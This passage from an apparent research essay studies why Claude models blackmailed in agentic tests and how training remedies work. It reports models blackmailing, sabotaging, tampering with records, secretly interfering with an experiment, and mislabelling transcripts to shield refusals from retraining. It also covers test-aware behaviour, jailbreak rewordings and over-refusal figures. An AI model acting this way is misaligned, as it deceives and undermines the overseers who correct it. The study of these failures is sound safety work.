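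This is good evidence that safety training itself did not teach Claude to blackmail, but weaker evidence against a side effect of training for other skills. The scaled-down run focused on alignment data, and the reinforcement learning in the longer account used only tasks aimed at making the model harmless. Neither experiment included the large amount of reinforcement learning on coding and mathematics that a commercial model gets. If that training had made Claude more ruthless about reaching its goals, these experiments would probably not have shown it.

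### What each kind of training achieved

Kutasov and colleagues then tried several remedies and reported the results using two measures that are easy to confuse. For Claude Sonnet 4, they averaged the rate of misbehaviour over three honeypots, which are tests that offer a model an unethical way to reach its goal. The three involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. For models they trained on documents, they reported only the rate of blackmail.

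| Training | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 million tokens of scenarios much like the tests, in which the AI does nothing wrong | Average of three honeypots | 22% | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with better ethical reasoning in the replies | Average of three honeypots | 22% | About 3% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users with ethical dilemmas | Average of three honeypots | 22% | The same gain |
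| Documents about Claude's constitution, with stories about good AIs | Blackmail only | 65% | 19% |

The last remedy started from a much higher rate than the others, on a different measure and in models with far less post-training, so its higher final figure does not mean it worked less well.

The most surprising result is how little the near-identical scenarios helped. The researchers generated about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI faced a temptation like the one in the test, and kept only those in which it resisted. Training on them removed less than a third of the misbehaviour. The replies improved when the researchers gave the model extra instructions while it wrote them, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to respect established rules. They deleted these instructions before training. The AI still resisted temptation in the new replies, but now it usually explained why. Scaling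 this dataset up to about 85 million tokens reduced the rate of misbehaviour to about 1 per cent.

The persona selection model offers an explanation. An AI that simply continues its work when it could commit sabotage might be principled, but it might also be cautious or have failed to notice the chance, so the example is weak evidence of the Assistant's character. An AI that weighs the temptation and rejects it for good reasons is much more likely to be principled. In a related variation, the researchers put an instruction to stop at nothing before well-behaved replies, and training on these reduced misbehaviour more. The same explanation fits this result, because good conduct is stronger evidence of good character when someone has just demanded the opposite.

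In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only comments on it. In one example, a security engineer at a power company asks whether automated defences should be able to cut off more of the network without human approval. Claude discusses the risks but declines to pick a threshold because it thinks the company's staff should choose it. Nothing in the example resembles blackmail, and the AI has no goal of its own to protect. Yet Kutasov and colleagues needed only 3 million tokens of such advice to match the gain from the scenarios. They say this is 28 times more efficient than using the 85-million-token set. The quality of the replies mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped a final step, in which Claude revised each reply to fit its constitution, the rate was 19 per cent.

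The constitution is Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. For the document training, Claude wrote imitation blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution, along with fiction in which AIs behave well. The researchers trained base models on these texts, then gave them only a little general chat training. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Some showed an AI setting boundaries or handling self-criticism in a healthy way. The researchers aren't sure whether these psychological themes mattered, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked as well.

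Another experiment fits the idea of a gap particularly well. The researchers took ordinary safety exercises, in which a user makes a harmful request, and added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that the model had no reason to use. They left the users' requests unchanged. Models trained with these additions improved somewhat faster on the honeypots. This would be expected if Claude's good conduct depends on the setting looking like a chat, because the additions made the training look less like one.

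### Whether the remedy reveals the cause

A feature that controls an output may not explain how the output arose, and a remedy for blackmail may likewise work without reversing its cause. In a short public post, Anthropic went further than its researchers had, saying it believed the original source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) reduced this to a single cause, reporting that Anthropic had traced the behaviour to science fiction.

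*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a critical post, argues that the experiments don't support so specific a claim. ("Hyperstition" here means the idea that writing about dangerous AI helps to bring it about.) The discussion beneath the post includes two other explanations that fit the same results. The model may have drawn on stories of people who blackmail each other and taken the role of the disgruntled employee, especially as the emails include an affair and a deadline that make little sense in the plot unless someone uses them. Or reinforcement learning may have given it a weak drive for power. In either case, a large number of stories about admirable AIs could have overwhelmed the original tendency.

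A commenter defended Anthropic by distinguishing the cause of the blackmail from the best fix for it. On this view, the stories matter mainly as evidence about the cause. They changed the model's behaviour even after some post-training, which shows that the pretraining prior affects how the model behaves on the test. The ethical advice may be the better fix, but its success is weak evidence of why the original Claude blackmailed anyone, because strong enough post-training could override almost any prior.

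I think the defence succeeds for the general claim about the prior, but not for the claim about evil AIs.

The 2025 test results also fit the narrower claim poorly, because some models misbehaved when their goal conflicted with the company's plans but nobody threatened to replace them. Self-preservation can't explain those cases. Researchers could test the role of stories about AI by making Alex a human employee who faces dismissal and letting the model write what he does next. If he resorted to blackmail just as often, the result could be explained without fiction about evil machines. Changing the pretraining data would be a more direct test, and other groups have tried this on smaller models.

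The gap and the prior are best understood as joint causes of the blackmail. On Anthropic's account, Claude blackmailed Johnson because its pretraining had made such behaviour likely in a story of this kind, its safety training did not cover the situation, and the scenario put it under pressure. Removing any of these conditions should reduce the blackmail. That explains why better safety data and better stories both worked, but it also means that neither success shows that the gap or the prior was *the* root cause. Anthropic's researchers emphasise the gap, which they were responsible for and could change most easily.

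According to the critical post, it is also convenient for an AI company to blame other people's writing. That doesn't make the explanation false, and the longer account puts much of the responsibility on Anthropic's own training. But as with the goblins, the evidence comes from the company that built the model. Anthropic released the code for the 2025 scenarios, so outsiders can repeat the tests, but they can't retrain Claude with the gap filled or the stories removed.

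### A perfect score on one test

Training can also stop a model from blackmailing people without removing whatever made it willing to. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios closely resembling the tests. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, which were later models not trained on those scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues had expected that training on the test would suppress the behaviour without fixing the underlying problem. In their experiments, such training also failed to improve the model's results on a broader automated assessment of its conduct, while the ethical advice did improve them.

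Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail evaluation. Haiku 4.5's score is little evidence that the behaviour was fixed, because its training included near copies of the test. Later models were trained without them, so their scores are better evidence.

Even a score of zero can depend on the model recognising that it is in a test. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, cite an experiment in which researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being evaluated. Its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent. Sonnet 4's rate was 79 per cent, so most of the improvement survived, but part of it seems to have depended on the model recognising the test.

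### New failures in summer 2026

Lynch and colleagues looked for other kinds of misconduct in newer models. They wrote scenarios set in fictional workplaces, had an AI auditor play the other characters, and revised the scenarios until a model misbehaved. They then ran each finished scenario 20 times per model. Because they had tailored the scenarios to particular models, the rates show that a behaviour recurs but aren't a fair basis for ranking the models.

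In one scenario, an AI company plans an experiment that the agent has opposed on AI welfare grounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. No Claude model interfered secretly, but Claude Opus 4.6 interfered without permission in 13 runs and told the team. In another scenario, the founder of a failed company asks the agent to tidy up records that show a suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 8 and Claude Opus 4.8 in 1. In a third, an agent finds that its company has published a misleading safety result. In one run, after trying and failing to email outside auditors, Claude Opus 4.5 gave a frightened employee evidence and helped her word a question about the result for a channel shared with researchers at other AI companies.

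The clearest evidence about causes comes from a simpler experiment. Lynch and colleagues gave models transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refuses an instruction, for example to help maintain a system for political surveillance. The models only had to label whether Sonnet had complied, and the correct label was always "non-compliant". When told that transcripts labelled non-compliant would be used to train future models out of such behaviour, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4 per cent of the time. When told this about transcripts labelled compliant, it gave the wrong label 3.3 per cent of the time. The transcripts were identical, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference.

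Models from other developers were much less affected, with GPT-5.5 giving the wrong label 11.1 per cent of the time. But the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to favour, and other models might be just as biased about something else. A stricter definition of compliance prevented most of Opus 4.8's errors, and it labelled 92.2 per cent of the transcripts correctly. With the original definition and an explicit option to decline, it still chose the wrong label 16.7 per cent of the time.

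Anthropic's repair therefore worked for blackmail but did not cover every kind of agent misconduct. The new failures may have a different cause. A model that mislabels a transcript to protect another model's refusal to spy on dissidents is probably not imitating a science fiction villain. In this case, the Assistant's own values seem to lead it to deceive the people it works for. If the blackmail and the false labels share a cause, it would have to be more general than stories about evil AI, such as a willingness to deceive people whenever honesty would threaten something the character cares about.

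## What fixing the root cause would mean

Anthropic's repair ended the blackmail in its tests but did not prevent the false labels, so there is no simple yes-or-no answer to whether the company fixed the root cause. A developer can be more precise by reporting how far the average rate of an output fell over a stated range of contexts.

### Measuring a fix

In symbols, the success of a fix is

fall in average rate = Σ_c D(c) × [r₀(c) − r₁(c)]

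Here c is a kind of context, D(c) is its share of the stated range, and r₀(c) and r₁(c) are the rates of the undesired output before and after the repair. If removing a factor brings the average close to zero, that factor was a root cause over that range, though it may not be one over a wider range.

Suppose a chatbot sometimes threatens people, and its developer retrains it on polite conversations. The numbers are invented.

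| Context | Threats before | Threats after | Share of the wider range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 2% | 0.1% | 50% |
| Tasks with tools | 10% | 9% | 30% |
| Long role play | 10% | 12% | 20% |

In ordinary chat, the repair removes 95 per cent of the threats. Across all three contexts, the average rate of threats falls only from 6 per cent to 5.15 per cent, a cut of about 14 per cent. The size of the cut also depends on each context's share of the range. If ordinary chat made up 98 per cent of the range and the other two contexts 1 per cent each, the same repair would remove about 86 per cent of the threats. Shares that match real use make sense for a harmless habit such as mentioning goblins. For blackmail, a developer might give more weight to tasks with tools, because a model that can send emails can do more damage.

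A low average can also make it hard to see where the remaining failures are. Dubiński and colleagues tested the insecure-code model with a Python template. After 10,000 helpful conversations, its average rate of misaligned answers was low, but misalignment was still substantial on two of the eight test questions. When they varied the share of insecure code in a mixed dataset, the average rate with the template rose steadily with that share, but on some questions the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. A developer should therefore report the rate for each context as well as the average.

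### Five targets of repair

A developer can try to fix the output, the context, the persona weights, a shared internal representation, or the data and rewards that gave the model its personas.

A filter blocks a harmful reply before it reaches the user, and refusal training teaches the model to decline the request. Both can leave the cause of the harmful reply in place, so the reply can return if someone gets past the filter or refusal. Strict filters and refusals also block good outputs. SafeLM, a small model whose developers built safety into its pretraining data, refused 33.2 per cent of harmless prompts in one comparison.

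Changing the context means, for example, deleting a line of the system prompt or stopping the model from searching the web for its own name. This removes some of the evidence about who is speaking but doesn't change the network. It fails when the same evidence comes from another source, as when Grok 4 found "MechaHitler" in its search results.

Most post-training acts at least partly on the persona weights, and so do inoculation prompting and activation capping. These methods make the Assistant more likely to be the one speaking, or keep bad examples from making it less likely. The other personas stay in the network and can return when the conversation gives enough evidence for them or when the setting differs from training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises Anthropic work in which MacDiarmid and colleagues found that standard alignment training made a misaligned model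 behave safely on chat-like prompts but not on agentic tasks. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models can learn "conditional personas", which appear only when the prompt contains a particular cue.

Steering against a shared internal representation can affect many personas at once, but it doesn't remove the data that produced the representation or other features that can cause the same output. It can make things worse if the developer picks the wrong direction. In one case, removing the insecure-code direction more than tripled another model's misalignment. The representation may also be useful, since a network probably needs some representation of manipulation to recognise a manipulative email.

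The remaining option is to change the data and rewards. This can prevent a model from learning a habit, but it doesn't remove one the model has already learned, and other data may teach the same habit. OpenAI had to filter its recycled text as well as remove the reward for goblins.

It is also hard to know which data to remove. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a tool that predicts what misbehaviour a dataset will cause, so that developers can clean the data before fine-tuning. The paper tests the tool on UltraChat, a collection of ordinary chat data, against removing a random half of the data and filtering with a conventional classifier. On multiple-choice tests of 15 kinds of misbehaviour, the tool's version of the data added the least misalignment in all four models, though it tied with the classifier in one. In simulated conversations, it reduced concerning behaviour only in the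 longest audits, which ran to 30 turns, so a developer who tested only short conversations would have missed that benefit.

### Changing what models read about AI

Fine-tuning data can only adjust personas that pretraining has already formed. Researchers have to alter the pretraining text to change the personas themselves. Altering that text is also the most direct way to test Anthropic's claim that stories about evil AI contributed to Claude's blackmail.

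Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four language models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 500 billion tokens of web text, then on another 50 billion in midtraining, a shorter stage at the end of pretraining that uses better data. They left the text unfiltered for one model. For another, they used a list of words and names to remove nearly everything about AI. They trained the other two on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. One model's documents described AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's described AIs behaving well.

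The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The researchers based 2,671 scenarios on articles and podcasts about AI safety, and wrote the synthetic documents to match these scenarios. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

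| Pretraining text | Bad choices, article scenarios | Bad choices, textbook scenarios | Article scenarios after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI material removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The last column gives results with a prompt that described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant. All four models had the same post-training, so the remaining differences came from pretraining.

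Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the benefit extended to the textbook scenarios. Tice and colleagues point out that many of the added documents show an AI considering the bad action and rejecting it. The model trained without AI material had almost no examples of an AI facing such a choice.

The evidence for blaming stories about evil AI is weaker. Random guessing would give 50 per cent, so the 45 per cent in the first row does not show a strong preference for misbehaviour. The word list also removed much neutral technical writing, and the extra bad examples had no effect on the textbook scenarios. Better evidence comes from changing the prompt. After post-training, telling the model trained on unchanged text that it was an AI assistant raised its rate of bad choices on the textbook scenarios from 29 to 39 per cent. The same words raised the rate by only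 about one percentage point in the model trained without AI material. This suggests that ordinary web text does teach a model to expect worse behaviour from something called an AI.

The third row shows that the model trained on extra accounts of bad AIs behaved better after post-training than the one trained on unchanged text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. But when they added the bad examples only in midtraining or afterwards, the rate stayed at 42 to 43 per cent after post-training, compared with 34 per cent for the unchanged text. So more bad text does not always produce a worse assistant, and a developer can't predict the effect by counting the bad examples.

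Fiction about good AIs also did little in these experiments. Tice and colleagues rewrote out-of-copyright novels to include a kind AI, such as a companion for Huckleberry Finn, but this worked far less well than the documents about high-stakes choices. They think that the novels spent too many words on plot and scenery, or that models of this size couldn't apply lessons from gentle stories to difficult choices. Kutasov and colleagues had more success with stories, but they used much larger models and fiction that explained the AI's reasons.

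The researchers' models were too small to carry out long tasks with tools, so the scenarios measured which action a model picked, not what it would do as an agent. They trained each version only once and used no reinforcement learning. They also acknowledge that the close match between the synthetic documents and the scenarios may explain much of the improvement.

### Giving the Assistant a place in pretraining

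In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added comments in the future Assistant's voice to the pretraining text. They took about 10 per cent of the documents in a large web collection, half harmful and half harmless by length, and inserted a short first-person reflection on the preceding text at a random point in each document. Another model wrote the reflections in line with a constitution for the Assistant. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and added only about 0.55 per cent to the text.

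The same special marker came before each reflection and, later in post-training, before the Assistant's replies. The network therefore learned to predict both the harmful document and what the Assistant would think of it. The grammatical person of the reflections seems to matter, since third-person reflections hardly improved how well the model followed the constitution in smaller trial runs.

The largest models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. Some were trained on the reflections from the start of pretraining, some only in midtraining, and some not at all. The researchers then tested the models on moral dilemmas that none of the training had targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them to keep the drug available. Models trained on the reflections from the start chose the risky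 option 18 percentage points less often than models never trained on them. Adding the same reflections only in midtraining gave no such improvement. For smaller models trained on a fifth as much text, the gain from early reflections was only about 2 points.

This seems to conflict with Tice and colleagues' results. They found that good examples in the last 1 per cent of pretraining worked almost as well after post-training as examples throughout. When no prompt described the model, it made bad choices 15.2 per cent of the time with late examples and 13.2 per cent with examples throughout. Differences between the tests may explain the conflict. Tice and colleagues' documents described situations like the ones in their scenarios, whereas Minder and colleagues' models had to apply general values to new dilemmas. Late examples may be enough to teach a model what to do in a familiar situation,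 while values that carry over to unfamiliar situations may need early examples. Neither group tested this explanation directly.

The effect of early reflections also depended on post-training. Minder and colleagues use the term "persona binding" for the step in which post-training attaches the Assistant to the persona from pretraining. When they post-trained on ordinary chat replies instead of replies in the same reflective voice, most of the benefit on the dilemmas did not appear. The persona was presumably still in the network, but the Assistant was not using it.

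To check that the values came from pretraining, they removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The models with early reflections still cited that article 21 per cent as often as they had with the full data, while models without reflections never cited it.

Minder and colleagues' evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that post-training can choose a persona but can't install values the model didn't learn in pretraining. They tried only one kind of post-training, on small models and without reinforcement learning, and they judged values by the probabilities the models assigned to fixed options. Kutasov and colleagues greatly improved Claude's conduct by training it on 3 million tokens of ethical advice after pretraining, but this may have brought out values Claude already had.

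### Less likely, but still available

Neither project removed the unwanted personas. Minder and colleagues did not intend to, since their models kept learning from the harmful documents. They describe the new persona as one "among a multitude of other personas".

Tice and colleagues showed more directly that bad personas survive. They fine-tuned all four of their models on harmful advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, and all became emergently misaligned. Good examples in pretraining did not consistently protect against this. After training on risky financial advice, the model with those examples recommended "absolute censorship" when a user asked what to do as ruler of the world.

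Even removing the AI material didn't help, probably because the word list targeted machines. It would have removed HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but kept most of the human tyrants and swindlers. A network can apply what it learns about human villains to the Assistant. To keep it from learning about villains, a developer would have to remove a large part of history, journalism and fiction from the training data.

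The pretraining changes therefore altered how likely the Assistant was to behave badly, but the network could still depict bad behaviour. Wolf and colleagues' theorem implies that a persona with any remaining probability may return if the prompt is long enough. Still, a user who never writes such a prompt may never encounter that persona, and a developer can measure how much prompting it takes to bring it back.

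### Telling a deep fix from a shallow one

A shallow fix depends on details of the training, such as the wording of the requests or the chat format. Researchers can test whether a fix is shallow by changing those details one at a time and measuring the rate of the undesired output again.

Rewording the request is the simplest test. Minder and colleagues used persuasive rephrasings, role-play instructions and prompts that another model kept revising until one worked. For most of these attacks, they counted a failure if any of five replies was harmful. This is stricter than checking one reply, and it suits a product that users can ask repeatedly. The rewordings should also include instructions against the behavior, because Dubiński and colleagues found that even telling a model not to produce unexpected characters could bring one out.

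Claude Sonnet 4's good conduct depended partly on the AI's name, so a developer could run every test with the product's name, an invented name and no name. If only the product's name gives good results, the fix has improved one character without changing the model's predictions of how AIs in general behave.

Tests with tools matter because an AI agent's mistakes are actions. The model in MacDiarmid and colleagues' study would have passed a chat-only test. The test also has to give the model a real use for the tools, since merely listing them in a conversation doesn't show how the model acts with them.

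To test a fix outside the usual chat format, Minder and colleagues replaced the special marker before the Assistant's replies with the ordinary word "assistant". All their models became much easier to jailbreak, but their choices in the moral dilemmas barely changed. The researchers also suppressed the direction in the network's activity that produces refusals. Resistance to jailbreaks fell sharply, most of all in the models trained on reflections, but those trained on them from the start still made the best moral choices. One training method can therefore produce a shallow fix for harmful requests and a deeper one for moral choices.

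The researchers suggest that a model with a clearer internal distinction between good and harmful behaviour may give an attacker a clearer target. If so, some repairs could be easier to undo by steering because the model learned them well.

Further training is the remaining test, and the result depends on the kind of training. Tice and colleagues trained their models on another 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions, and the rates of bad choices hardly changed. Minder and colleagues trained theirs on 60,000 examples from chemistry teaching. Those models complied with about 2 per cent of direct harmful requests before this training and 20 to 60 per cent afterwards. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2 per cent. The fix was fragile but took little data to maintain, and a developer who retrains a model regularly could include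 those examples each time.

Any of these tests stops being useful if the developer has trained the model on near copies of it, as Anthropic once did with its blackmail test. Kutasov and colleagues recommend looking for a possible root cause, testing it (for instance by training with and without a suspect set of tasks), and then checking the fix on an evaluation unlike any of the training data. That evaluation gives the best evidence that the fix works in contexts nobody thought to include in training.

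### When a narrow fix is enough

Some faults are narrow. If a chatbot gives the wrong opening hours for one museum because of an outdated web page, correcting the page fixes the root cause in every context that matters. Kutasov and colleagues, who otherwise argue for broad training, say it is "sensible" to train directly on some narrow problems, such as a weakness to one particular jailbreak. They object to training directly on blackmail because they think blackmail is a sign of a much broader failure.

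Narrow fixes are also quick. xAI could delete the three lines from Grok's prompt as soon as it had identified them. Each of Tice and colleagues' small models took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 AI chips to train, and a commercial model would need far more. While people are receiving threats, a developer should block the threats before looking for their origin.

A broad repair can do damage. Training on examples of good AIs lowered the scores of Tice and colleagues' models by an average of 2 to 4 percentage points across seven tests of knowledge and reasoning. Safety training may also weaken a model's fiction. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested how well leading models played characters at four moral levels, from paragons to villains, and they did worse at each step down. They had the most trouble with deceitful and manipulative characters, and often replaced subtle malice with crude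 aggression. The researchers think safety training is responsible, but villains may simply be harder to write. Comparing each model with its base model would help separate the two explanations.

A developer who managed to delete every bad persona would also remove the convincing villains that people have good reasons to want. A novelist may need a murderer who seems charming, and a bank may want to train its staff with a realistic fraudster. The Assistant might also become less able to protect its users, because a model that can't predict what a manipulator would say next may be worse at warning someone about one.

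A request for fiction can be a jailbreak in which a villain's speech contains working instructions for making a poison. The developer has to judge whether the reply would be dangerous outside the story, and an output filter may work better here than any change to the persona.

A model can keep the ability to describe bad behaviour without the tendency to choose it. Tice and colleagues gave their scenarios to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. As a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, it chose the bad action less than 1 per cent of the time. When they asked it what a misaligned AI would choose, it picked that action 99 per cent of the time. Recognising the bad option is much easier than writing a good villain, but the same comparison could work for fiction. A developer would measure how often the model makes threats when nobody has asked for a villain, and how good its villains are when a user requests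 one. A successful repair would reduce the threats without making the villains less convincing.
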